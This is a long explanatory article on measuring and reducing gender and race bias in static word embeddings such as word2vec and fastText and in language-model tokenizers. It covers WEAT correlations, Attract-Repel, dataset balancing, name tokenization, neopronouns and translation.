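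The coreference embeddings were trained on 440 million words of Wikipedia, and the hate speech embeddings on 38 million words of English tweets or 143 million words of Spanish tweets. For English, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used WEAT tests 6 to 8, replacing the first names in test 6 with words like *he* and *woman* because WinoBias contains no names. For Spanish, they used their rebalanced word lists.

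### Removing sentences before training

Their first method for changing the bias was dataset balancing, which alters the training text. They started from the WEAT word lists, added each word's 100 nearest neighbours in a ready-made embedding and deleted odd entries by hand, which left 200 to 400 words. They then searched the text for sentences that pair a gendered word with a stereotyped one, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", which fits the stereotype, or "He was a talented housekeeper", which contradicts it. To reduce bias, they removed some of the sentences that fit stereotypes, and to increase it, they removed some that contradict them. They never removed more than 5% of the text.

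Suppose a corpus has 900 sentences with *she* and *housekeeper* and 300 with *he* and *housekeeper*. Removing 600 of the 900 makes the two counts equal, but it also halves the number of times *housekeeper* appears, from 1,200 to 600, which can change the word's vector for reasons unrelated to gender.

The method comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), which used it differently. Their system for detecting toxic comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", because *gay* appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments. They added 4,620 harmless texts containing such words, labelled as non-toxic, to the system's 127,820 training comments. This improved the system's accuracy on test sentences about identity groups, while adding the same number of random texts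 did not. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues instead deleted sentences from the text used to train embeddings, and the success of the original method is little evidence of how well this would work.

### Attract-Repel

The other method, Attract-Repel, edits the finished vectors. Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, using word pairs from dictionaries. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues gave it pairs based on stereotypes instead. To reduce bias, they treated *she* and *analyst* as synonyms, and *she* and *housekeeper* as antonyms. To increase bias, they swapped the two lists.

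The program works through the pairs in small batches. For two "synonyms" with vectors a and b, it tries to reduce this cost:

max(0, δ + a · t − a · b) + max(0, δ + b · t′ − a · b)

Here t is the vector in the batch closest to a, apart from b, and t′ is the one closest to b, apart from a. The margin δ sets how much closer a and b should be to each other than to these rivals. For "antonyms", the cost is:

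max(0, δ′ + a · b − a · t) + max(0, δ′ + a · b − b · t′)

This time t and t′ are the vectors furthest from a and b. A third term, λ times the distance each vector has moved, penalizes large changes.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024), which repeated the English experiments, gives the original settings as δ = 0.6, δ′ = 0 and λ = 0.000000001. Suppose that *she* has a dot product of 0.2 with *analyst* and 0.5 with *housekeeper*, the closest other word in the batch. The first part of the loss is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9. The program lowers it by moving *analyst* towards *she* and *housekeeper* away from *she*.

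The loss reaches zero only when *she* is closer to *analyst* than to the other word by 0.6, not when it is equally close to both, so with enough training the method would reverse the stereotype. The third term hardly prevents this, because λ is so small. The changes stay limited because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues stopped after at most five iterations.

They plotted the vectors before and after and confirmed that both of their methods had changed the clusters that projection leaves intact.

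### What happened to the gaps

The correlations differed by task, by algorithm and sometimes by debiasing method:

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive, for precision and recall | None significant |
| English hate speech, gender: precision | None | None |
| English hate speech, gender: recall | Positive after Attract-Repel, negative after balancing | Same signs, but stronger |
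| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision, with both methods |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision, with both methods | Positive for recall, after balancing only |

Only coreference with word2vec comes close to the clear positive correlation that every cell would show if WEAT were a reliable guide to bias in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that developers should measure bias in the application itself.

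Some of the correlations may be due to chance. Each combination of task, algorithm, WEAT test and type of gap was a separate experiment, which makes 32 experiments before any split by method. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant even if WEAT scores were unrelated to the gaps in any application.

In English hate speech detection, the correlation between WEAT and the recall gap was positive for one debiasing method and negative for the other. When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues pooled the results, these correlations cancelled out, and WEAT seemed unrelated to the recall gap. Their appendix, which separates the results by method, also shows that changing the embeddings affected precision more than recall, even though only recall had any correlation with WEAT.

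A positive correlation between WEAT scores and the recall gap doesn't necessarily mean that reducing WEAT bias makes the system fairer. With the original vectors, recall was six points lower for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, a gap of −6 (men minus women). After Attract-Repel, a lower WEAT score went with a more negative gap, so recall for men fell further below recall for women. Balancing instead brought recall for the two groups closer together.

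It is also unclear why WEAT tests 6 to 8 should predict this gap, because moving *she* closer to *physics* has no obvious effect on whether a program recognises an insult.

### The unmodified vectors

Before any debiasing, fastText and word2vec produced different gender gaps in English hate speech detection. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. Tweets that a fastText system removed as abuse of women would therefore be harmless more often than those it removed as abuse of men.

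The test set contains 1,837 tweets aimed at men and 1,594 aimed at women. If the system flags about 500 tweets in each group and about 80% of those flags are correct, the difference in precision between the groups has a standard error of about 2.5 points. By this rough estimate, the gap for fastText is too large to be due to chance in which tweets were sampled, but the gap for word2vec might not be.

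Subwords could explain why fastText had the larger precision gap. People often misspell insults on purpose, and fastText gives similar vectors to similar spellings, which could change what the system flags. But recall was the same for both algorithms, and we would expect it to differ too if subwords were responsible. Whatever the cause, the result doesn't support the idea that fastText is less biased.

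### Why the Spanish results are hard to interpret

In Spanish, balancing changed the measured bias much less than Attract-Repel did. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that one English word often corresponds to several Spanish forms, and that finding and changing them all is difficult. The embedding they used to expand the word lists also favoured formal language, which is rare on Twitter. The tests for migrants rely on first names, but people on Twitter tend to use account names.

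Subwords might make debiasing easier here. *Científico* and *científica* ("scientific") share 26 of their 34 n-grams. If a developer removes sentences that contain only one of these forms, fastText will also partly adjust the vector of the other, which word2vec will not do directly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

The gender test has a further problem. They describe modifying the Spanish embeddings by changing how strongly male and female terms were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, but their Spanish WEAT for gender measures associations with science and the arts. There is little reason to expect changing the first association to change the second, and this alone could explain why the WEAT scores varied so little.

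The systems also detected abuse of women more accurately than abuse of migrants, with F-scores in the high 80s and low 60s respectively. By the measure Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used, the systems were never biased against women. For migrants, fastText's recall gap followed WEAT after balancing but not after Attract-Repel. The researchers expected this pattern if subwords make fastText more sensitive to changes in the text. For gender, however, fastText responded equally to both methods, which they write makes it hard to draw conclusions.

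### Do shared n-grams explain the fastText result?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues were not surprised that fastText showed no correlation in coreference. They attribute this to subwords, which connect many words with each other. In their example, the vector for *childish* includes parts for *child* and *ish*, and for shorter pieces such as `ch`. It is hard to predict how a change in the training text will affect every word that contains `ch`. They suggest that this may make fastText more resistant to bias at first, as Lauscher and Glavaš had proposed, but also "more complicated to debias".

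The example is slightly exaggerated, because fastText by default uses n-grams of at least three characters, so `ch` has no vector of its own. *Teacher* and *childish* both contain `ch` but share no n-grams.

Changing the training text for one word still affects other words that share its n-grams, as the earlier analysis of training steps showed. *Housekeeper* and *goalkeeper* share 14 n-grams, so removing sentences about female housekeepers also removes some of the training that *goalkeeper* would have received.

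Shared n-grams don't explain the results for Attract-Repel, which, like hard debiasing, edits the finished vectors. Moving *housekeeper* away from *she* doesn't move *goalkeeper* unless *goalkeeper* is also in the batch. If shared n-grams were the problem, fastText should have behaved like word2vec after Attract-Repel and differently after balancing. But in coreference, fastText showed no significant correlation under any condition.

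Subwords could still matter indirectly because they influence each word's starting position in Attract-Repel, and the effect of an edit can depend on that position. But this is unrelated to how predictably a change in the text spreads through the vocabulary.

Even for balancing, an unpredictable change in the vectors does not necessarily weaken the correlation. WEAT and the coreference system use the same finished vectors, so if removing sentences shifts some words unexpectedly, the shift can affect both measures. The correlation would weaken only if the shared n-grams moved the words in the WEAT lists differently from the occupations in WinoBias. This is possible because the lists have little in common. For example, Test 6 represents careers with words like *salary* and *office*, while WinoBias uses occupations like *physician* and *secretary*.

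The hate speech results also count against the explanation. If fastText responded less predictably, its correlations should be weaker than those of word2vec. In English they were stronger, both after Attract-Repel and after balancing.

The correlations for word2vec and fastText may not really differ. Katô and Miyao used 45 embeddings in each setting, which they describe as more than twice as many as in the original study, so the original had at most 22. With 20 embeddings, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant. If word2vec had a correlation of 0.50 and fastText one of 0.30, only the first would be significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

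### Correlation and difficulty

A weak correlation between WEAT and a performance gap doesn't mean that either is hard to reduce. Consider four invented fastText embeddings and three invented word2vec ones:

| Embedding | WEAT | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, original | 1.0 | 10 |
| fastText, version A | 0.1 | 10 |
| fastText, version B | 1.0 | 1 |
| fastText, version C | 0.1 | 1 |
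| word2vec, original | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| word2vec, version A | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| word2vec, version B | 0.96 | 9.6 |

Here fastText is easier to debias than word2vec, because version C of fastText has little bias by either measure, while no version of word2vec is much better than the original. But WEAT does not help find the best version of fastText, since the correlation is exactly zero for fastText, compared with a perfect correlation for word2vec.

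To show that fastText is harder to debias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues would need to compare how much the same intervention reduces the gap for each algorithm. They must have collected the numbers for this, since they measured every gap before and after each change, but they used those numbers only to compute correlations.

Some studies report how far WEAT scores fall, but their results differ. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) reports that hard debiasing with a gender direction based on proper nouns changed GloVe's science and arts score from 1.34 to −0.48, but lowered fastText's only from 1.48 to 0.85. This supports the claim that fastText is harder to debias. But the paper's conceptor method left similar scores in both, 0.65 for GloVe and 0.75 for fastText. In Fersini and colleagues' study, hard debiasing removed nearly all of fastText's measured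 bias on the same test. The choice of words for the gender direction may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

### A repetition with matching words

Katô and Miyao suspected that WEAT had failed to predict the gaps because it measured a different bias from the application tests. WEAT 7 concerns school subjects ("boys are good at maths"), while WinoBias concerns occupations. They therefore repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the application tests. For coreference, they ran WEAT on the occupations in WinoBias and the pronouns *he*, *him*, *she* and *her*. For hate speech, they selected words typical of hateful tweets, harmless tweets, tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women.

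These are the correlations between WEAT and the gaps. WinoBias has two types of sentence, and in type 2 the grammar also helps to identify the right person:

| Gap | word2vec, matching words | fastText, matching words | word2vec, WEAT 6 | fastText, WEAT 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference type 1, precision | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Coreference type 1, recall | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.04 | −0.09 |
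| Coreference type 2, precision | 0.91 | 0.88 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Coreference type 2, recall | 0.90 | 0.89 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| Hate speech, precision | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Hate speech, recall | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.15 | 0.22 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted the coreference gaps very well for both word2vec and fastText. WEAT 6 did not predict them for either algorithm, and tests 7 and 8 gave similar results. Neither case showed the contrast between the two algorithms that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had tried to explain.

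Choosing better words for WEAT raised its correlation with fastText's bias in coreference to around 0.9. This is the strongest evidence against the explanation that shared n-grams make that bias unpredictable.

Katô and Miyao trained on about seven times as much Wikipedia text as the original study, converted it to lower case and used rank correlations. These differences may be why they didn't find the original correlation for word2vec either. Neither study specifies whether its fastText embeddings were trained with skip-gram or CBOW.

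Katô and Miyao also changed which words they modified when they changed the words in the test. In the tests with matching words, they used the occupations both to modify the embeddings and to measure them. In the tests with WEAT 6 to 8, they modified words about careers, maths and the arts, so the occupations may hardly have moved. The high correlations therefore show that pushing occupations towards or away from *he* and *she* changes both WEAT and the coreference system, but not that WEAT would predict the gap between embeddings that differ for other reasons.

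These results also don't separate the two methods of changing bias. Each correlation covers all 45 embeddings in a setting, of which one was unmodified, 20 came from balancing and 24 from Attract-Repel. In principle, fastText could still respond less predictably to balancing, although any such effect is probably small given a correlation of 0.9.

Even when WEAT scores correlate well with bias in an application, a score of zero doesn't mean the application is unbiased. With the word2vec embeddings whose WEAT score was close to zero, the coreference system still did about ten points better on stereotypical sentences. For this reason, Katô and Miyao advise against using WEAT as a substitute for testing the application.

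For hate speech, the correlations remained weak even with matching words. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, whereas WinoBias directly tests the link between an occupation and a pronoun. Their results for the gap between tweets in African-American English and white-sounding English were also weak.

The signs of these correlations are more encouraging. If the vectors associate one group with hateful words, the system should flag more tweets about or by that group, which raises recall and lowers precision. Katô and Miyao used this reasoning to work out the expected sign of each correlation. With matching words, all eight correlations for precision and recall, covering gender and race in both algorithms, have the expected sign. But only one is significant (0.33, for gender and recall in word2vec), and the eight are not independent, so the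 signs only hint at a relationship and at similar behavior in fastText and word2vec.

Experiments on language models have also found that results depend on the choice of test data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with bias in an application when computed on one dataset, but barely correlated with it (r² = 0.025) when computed on another.

### Other tests with applications

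Debiasing static vectors can reduce bias in an application. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which a coreference system showed substantially less bias on WinoBias when it used GN-GloVe, a debiased version of GloVe, instead of standard GloVe. The system did about as well on ordinary text with either set of vectors. Gonen and Goldberg still found gender clusters in GN-GloVe, so clusters that survive debiasing don't rule out an improvement in the application.

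*Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* reports that coreference systems using word2vec, GloVe or fastText vectors all scored slightly higher on ordinary text after the vectors were debiased. This is some evidence that debiasing fastText doesn't have to make an application less accurate.

In a PhD thesis, Elsafoury compared 15 static embeddings on six hate speech datasets. Elsafoury measured how strongly the embeddings link marginalised groups with offensive language, rather than measuring associations with careers or maths, and found evidence that bias affects hate speech detection. This fits Katô and Miyao's argument that an intrinsic measure should concern the same bias as the application.

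Goldfarb-Tarrant's thesis, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2024), keeps the original recommendation that researchers should not use the most common intrinsic measure to predict bias in applications. It instead recommends information-theoretic probing, which tests how easily a program can extract information such as gender from a model's vectors.

These questions still matter in practice because static embeddings take little compute to run and many language tasks use them, as *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) notes. But nobody appears to have tested directly whether subwords make an application harder to debias. A researcher could train fastText with and without n-grams on the same text, remove the same sentences from both, and compare how far the coreference gap falls. If Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues are right, the gap should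 fall less, or less consistently, in the version with n-grams. Attract-Repel could serve as a control because it edits the finished vectors the same way in both versions.

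## How far does this carry over to language models?

Language models also build words from smaller parts, but they share those parts differently. fastText adds up the vectors of all the overlapping n-grams in a word's spelling. A language model usually cuts text into pieces that don't overlap, called tokens, and looks up one vector for each. It then passes these vectors through many layers, which combine them with the rest of the sentence. Frequent words such as *she* and *nurse* usually get a token of their own, so they share no token vectors with other words. Shared spelling therefore mainly affects rare words and names, though every word is still affected by the layers, which all words share.

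### How a tokenizer chooses its pieces

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a close relative. The tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, starts from single characters. It repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in its own training text. Suppose that this text contains *he* six times, *she* five times, *her* four times and *xir* once. (*Xir* is a form of *xe*, one of several neopronouns that some people use instead of *he* or *she*.) The first three joins are:

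| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `h` + `e` | 15 | `he` |
| 2 | `s` + `he` | 5 | `she` |
| 3 | `he` + `r` | 4 | `her` |

If the tokenizer stops there, *he*, *she* and *her* are one token each, and *xir* is still split into three letters. *Where*, which isn't in the text, would become `w`, `her` and `e`, so it would share a vector with *her*. Real tokenizers usually avoid this overlap by marking the pieces that begin a word.

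A real vocabulary might have 32,000 pieces. BERT uses a variant called WordPiece, which divides each pair's count by the counts of its two parts, and so favours pairs whose parts seldom occur apart. Neither method uses meaning or grammar. Different models can split the same word differently. For example, *Nancy* is one token in BERT, but GPT-2 splits it into `N` and `ancy` (An and Rudinger, 2023, *Nichelle and Nancy*).

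In fastText, *her* and *teacher* share three n-grams. In a language model where each is a single token, they share no tokens, so adjusting the token vector of *her* leaves that of *teacher* unchanged. Rarer words can still share tokens. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) shows that BPE splits *xir*, *zir* and *hir* so that all three end in the token `ir`.

Each training step also adjusts the model's layers, which process every word. Training on a sentence about a nurse can therefore change how the model processes *engineer*, even if the two words share no pieces. The layers can also compensate for the effect of a shared piece. fastText adds the same vector for an n-gram in every word that contains it, but a language model can learn to treat `ir` differently after `x` than after `h`.

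Shared spelling matters less in contextual models than in fastText, though it was the reason Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues gave for expecting similar trouble there. They wrote that contextual models always use some kind of subword, which is almost true. One exception is Transformer-XL, which has a vocabulary of over 267,000 whole words, according to *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021). But even in a model like that, all words pass through the same layers.

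### Models that read characters

A character-level model has one vector for each character. A byte-level model has one for each of the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. In both, every English word shares its units with thousands of others. But the vector for `e` carries almost no information about any particular word, so the model's layers have to form nearly all of each word's representation. ELMo and CharacterBERT are closer to fastText because they combine character vectors into an initial vector for each word before the layers process it.

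*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used characters to test whether tokenization causes a bias against African American English. Current tokenizers split this dialect slightly more than Standard American English, producing about seven extra tokens per 100 words. For example, *building* might be one token, while *buildin'* becomes `build`, `in` and an apostrophe. Yang also found that every family of models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved reasoning problems less accurately when the problems were in African American English.

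Yang then gave nine smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families the same problems split into single characters. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. It should have closed if uneven splitting of the prompt had caused it. A simple classifier could still tell the two dialects apart using the models' internal vectors, with an accuracy of at least 86%.

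The way the tokenizer splits the prompt is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Tokenization could still play a part, because all nine models had learned from ordinary tokens, and uneven splitting during training could have shaped their layers. A better test would be to train a model on characters from the start. Non-standard dialects also don't always need more tokens. In Yang's data, Indian and Singaporean English took slightly fewer than the standard version.

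### Does splitting matter apart from frequency?

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that developers must treat tokenization as a potential source of bias. Its effect is hard to isolate because tokenizers split rare words more, and models also know less about rare words, having seen them less often. Comparing whole words with split words therefore mixes the effect of splitting with the effect of rarity.

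Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of splitting from that of frequency in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. BPE adds pieces to the vocabulary one at a time, so a vocabulary limited to 32,000 pieces leaves out the 32,001st. Pieces just before and just after this cutoff are about equally common, but only those after it are split into two tokens. Any jump in the model's predictions at the cutoff should therefore come from splitting.

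In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, a string with its own token got up to 17 times the probability it would have had as two tokens. In models with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would show no difference, so the effect reflects imperfect learning. But the effect grew as training went on.

Lesci and colleagues didn't study social groups, but if words for women or minorities fall below the cutoff more often, the model will tend to underestimate their probability by more than their rarity alone would explain. The study's estimate is an average for pieces near the cutoff and may not apply to much rarer names.

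### First names

Wolfe and Caliskan looked up 3,757 American first names in four models and labelled each name by the race and gender of most people who have it. These are the percentages of names with a token of their own:

| Model | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.9 | 56.3 | 30.8 | 8.1 |
| XLNet | 59.0 | 53.1 | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| T5 | 32.8 | 21.9 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
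| GPT-2 | 53.5 | 43.8 | 21.1 | 54.1 |

The last figure for GPT-2 is probably a misprint, since Wolfe and Caliskan write that white men's names have the highest share in every model. The gap between men's and women's names is larger than the gap between white and Black men's names.

Name frequency explains most of this pattern. The median white man's name appears 28,455 times in Wikipedia, compared with 1,566 times for the median Black woman's name. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it has its own token ranged from 0.63 in T5 to 0.84 in BERT.

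Wolfe and Caliskan also gave each name a WEAT-style association score. The dilution idea for fastText suggests that rarer names should pick up fewer stereotypes. BERT fit this pattern for women's names, as more common names were more strongly associated with family than with career (a correlation of −0.55), but GPT-2 and T5 showed almost no such relationship. For the names of racial minorities, BERT showed the opposite pattern, with rarer names more strongly associated with unpleasant words (a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness). This correlation disappeared when they used eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words instead of 25 of each.

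Context also affected rare names less than common ones. Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing *Taylor* and replaced it with each of the other names. In the BERT layer that best captured word meaning, the average cosine similarity between a name's vectors in different sentences was 0.84 for split names and 0.77 for whole ones. Part of this difference may arise because each piece of a split name always has the same other pieces beside it.

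They interpreted the result as overfitting, meaning that the models had memorised the few contexts in which these names appeared in training. This interpretation relied on a second measurement, which compared each name's vectors in different layers. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported a coding error in that measurement, and after the correction the correlation with frequency was no longer significant. The error does not affect the cosine result, but the case for overfitting is now much weaker.

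An and Rudinger tested whether race and gender still matter when names have the same number of tokens. They chose 686 names, with at most 30 for each combination of race, gender and token count. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the name shouldn't affect the answer. They recorded how often a BERT model chose wrong answers that contained a particular word. With *Nichelle* in the question, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing *violent*, or 3.4%.

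Each name had a list of 736 such rates, one per word. An and Rudinger checked whether a simple rule could tell from these lists which of two groups a name belonged to. With a fair model, the rule would be right about 50% of the time. It perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's names, even when all the names were single tokens. It also separated names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of tokens. Most of the other comparisons gave similar results, although the pattern was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2.

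Giving every name its own token would therefore not make BERT treat racial groups equally. The evidence that token count has an effect of its own is less convincing, because An and Rudinger didn't hold frequency constant, and names with more tokens are usually rarer. High accuracy also shows only that the model consistently treats two groups differently, not how large the difference is or which group it harms.

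Lesci and colleagues' method could settle the question about token count. A researcher could compare the bias of names just inside the vocabulary cutoff with that of names just outside it. Names in the two groups would be about equally common, and the test could use existing models.

### Neopronouns

Ovalle and colleagues got closer to isolating the effect of splitting by changing the tokens while keeping the training text the same. They used the Pythia models, whose tokenizer keeps *he*, *she* and *her* whole but splits most neopronouns. Each test gives a person's name and pronouns, then a sentence with a gap, and the model has to choose the right pronoun from several of the same grammatical form.

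They fine-tuned the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced 10% of the pronouns with forms of *xe*. In one version, they kept the original tokens. In another, they gave each form of *xe* a new token. They also tried training only the table of token vectors and leaving the layers unchanged. These are the percentages of correct pronouns:

| Version | *he* | *she* | *xe* |
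|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 96.8 | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Whole model, original tokens | 89.6 | 86.1 | 14.5 |
| Whole model, new tokens | 94.8 | 83.5 | 37.8 |
| Token vectors only, original tokens | 86.5 | 72.9 | 16.8 |
| Token vectors only, new tokens | 85.0 | 72.2 | 53.6 |

With the same text, the new tokens more than doubled the accuracy for *xe*. They also helped in a grammar test, where the model preferred ungrammatical sentences with a word such as *the* or *those* before the pronoun 89% of the time after fine-tuning with the original tokens and 27% of the time with the new ones.

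This is good evidence that sharing pieces can hurt. The piece `ir` carries what the model has learned about it from other words, whereas a new token belongs to one pronoun. fastText similarly has a separate row for each whole word in its training vocabulary, so a neopronoun in that vocabulary wouldn't depend on shared pieces as much as *xir* does in Pythia.

Some of the improvement may come from how the test works, because the model picks the candidate with the highest probability, and Lesci and colleagues' results suggest that a single token has an advantage there. Splitting also doesn't explain the whole problem, since *xe* is already one token in Pythia. Rarity alone could account for much of the poor result before fine-tuning. Larger models were no better, and the 1.4-billion-parameter version chose *xe* correctly only 0.3% of the time.

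The most successful version's accuracy with *he* also fell, from 96.8% to 85.0%. Ovalle and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off for helping the most disadvantaged group, but add that the right balance depends on the people affected.

### Gender in translation

When a program translates *doctor* into German, it has to choose between *Arzt* and *Ärztin*. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues studied such choices in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023), which covers translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. In every test sentence, a pronoun shows the person's gender. The researchers found that tokenizers split feminine job titles into more pieces than masculine ones, and forms that go against a stereotype into more pieces than forms that fit it.

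Eluz and colleagues conclude that how often a form of a job title occurs matters more for translation accuracy than how it is split into tokens. When one form of a title had more tokens than the other, the models tended to translate it less accurately. The correlation was significant in all three languages for stereotypes (between −0.37 and −0.41), but not for gender. Once they took into account how often each form occurs in a sample of the training text, no significant link between token count and accuracy remained.

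The imbalance in frequency is large. For every gender-neutral German form such as `Mechaniker*in`, the sample had 193 feminine forms and 1,845 masculine ones. But the study covered only 45 to 67 pairs of job titles per language, so it could have missed a moderate effect of splitting.

Eluz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models' token vectors on short sentences such as "She is the doctor", half about men and half about women. This made the translations more accurate and reduced the gender gap. When they also gave each job title its own token, the gap shrank slightly more in German but widened in Spanish and Hebrew, and translation quality fell in all three languages.

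This contrasts with the large benefit that new tokens brought for neopronouns. One likely reason is the amount of training. Ovalle and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of biographies, while Eluz and colleagues trained for about ten minutes on short template sentences. A new token for *Ärztin* was trained only on those sentences, whereas the pieces it replaced had been trained on the whole corpus. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether splitting does harm.

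Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, in *How to Split* (2021), avoided this problem by training each system from scratch. They built systems that translate English speech into French and Italian text, changing only how the systems split the translated words. Besides BPE and single characters, they tried DPE, a statistical method related to BPE, and two methods that try to follow the grammatical parts of words, Morfessor and LMVR. Gender accuracy in the table is the percentage of gendered words with the right form. Quality is the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one:

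| Method | French: gender accuracy | French: quality | Italian: gender accuracy | Italian: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 65.2 | 28.3 | 67.5 | 21.6 |
| Characters | 68.9 | 26.9 | 71.7 | 21.0 |
| DPE | 68.6 | 27.6 | 68.9 | 21.8 |
| Morfessor | 67.1 | 27.7 | 65.5 | 21.6 |
| LMVR | 65.4 | 28.2 | 69.8 | 21.8 |
| BPE and characters | 68.0 | 28.5 | 70.1 | 22.3 |

Characters gave the best gender accuracy in both languages, about four points higher than BPE, but the lowest overall quality. The system in the last row learns to produce both character and BPE output, and uses the BPE output. It kept most of the gain in gender accuracy without losing quality.

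The improvement was largest for women talking about themselves, where the only clue to gender is the speaker's voice. Splitting words into characters raised accuracy on these feminine forms from 37% to 48% in French and from 33% to 48% in Italian, although guessing would give about 50%. Gaido and colleagues warn against using voice as a clue in real products, because doing so can misgender people. When the sentence itself showed that the person was a woman, splitting words into characters still raised accuracy by more than four points.

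Every system learned from the same text, so word frequency can't explain these differences. Gaido and colleagues suggest that making the gender ending a separate unit helps. BPE splits French *adoptée* ("adopted", feminine) into `adop` and `tée`, and the masculine *adopté* into `adop` and `té`. DPE leaves the feminine `e` as a separate unit, so the system can learn its meaning once and apply it to many words. The number of pieces doesn't seem to be the problem, since in French DPE added the most extra pieces to feminine forms and still came close to the best accuracy. The explanation about separate endings comes from inspecting 50 sentences per system and is an untested hypothesis.

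fastText has no vector for a single final letter, as with the Spanish ending -a, so in this respect a character-level model can separate gender from the rest of the word better.

Findings on character-level systems conflict. According to Eluz and colleagues, a 2022 study by Libovický and colleagues found about the same gender bias in character-level and subword systems that translate text into Czech and German. The benefit of using characters may therefore depend on the language, or on whether the system translates speech or text.

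### Can researchers trace a model's bias to its training text?

Brunet and colleagues' shortcut for GloVe doesn't work for language models. A language model's layers help predict every word, so its Hessian doesn't split into small blocks. For a model with 850 million parameters, the Hessian would have about a hundred times as many entries as the full Hessian they avoided computing for their newspaper embedding. This problem would remain even if every word had its own token.

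A researcher can still measure a document's gradient, which shows the direction in which training on that document would move the model's parameters. Yang did this for nine models, using the same problems written in Standard American English and in African American English. The gradients for the two versions of a problem differed more than those for two unrelated documents in Standard American English, even though both versions should teach a model much the same thing.

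This makes the effect of a corpus change hard to predict, though for a different reason than in fastText. A developer can't assume that adding text in one dialect will improve the model in the other, even if the content is identical. But Yang measured the gradients of models that had already finished their main training, so the results show how those models would respond to further text, not which documents caused their existing bias.

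Another approach is to change the training text at one stage and see whether the bias changes. An and Rudinger replaced the names in their fine-tuning questions so that every race, gender and token count appeared equally often, which made the training set 16 times larger. The model still treated the groups of names differently. They infer that the bias comes mainly from pre-training, the earlier and much longer stage in which a model learns from general text. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it rests on the failure of one remedy.

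Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, give some evidence that language models' associations with names are linked to pre-training. When models continued sentences such as "Donald is a", the continuations for *Donald* differed substantially from those for other names and were often unusually negative. The associations depended on the training corpus, and further pre-training on different text seemed to reduce them.

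Rebalancing the text can also strengthen stereotypes. In Eluz and colleagues' German experiment, fine-tuning with the new tokens reduced the gap in accuracy between masculine and feminine forms from 9.6 to 1.1 points, but the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical forms rose from 12.5 to 21.7 points. The stereotype gap also rose in Spanish. A developer who measured only the gender gap would have missed these increases. Eluz and colleagues don't explain why a balanced set of sentences would make stereotypes stronger.

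Tokenizers provide one clue about training text that a company keeps secret. Since BPE keeps common words whole, Eluz and colleagues propose counting the tokens in masculine and feminine job titles to estimate how unequally the two forms appear in the text. If *Arzt* is one token and *Ärztin* is three, the masculine form was probably more common. This estimate covers only frequency, so it can't show whether the text describes women in stereotyped ways. It also assumes that the tokenizer and the model learned from similar text.

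### Do bias scores predict how a language model behaves?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the relationship between intrinsic and extrinsic bias to be at least as unclear in contextual models as in static embeddings. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) reports that two 2022 studies, one by Cao and colleagues and one by Kaneko and colleagues, tested this and found only weak correlations. The result may also depend on the test data, as it did in *Choose Your Lenses*.

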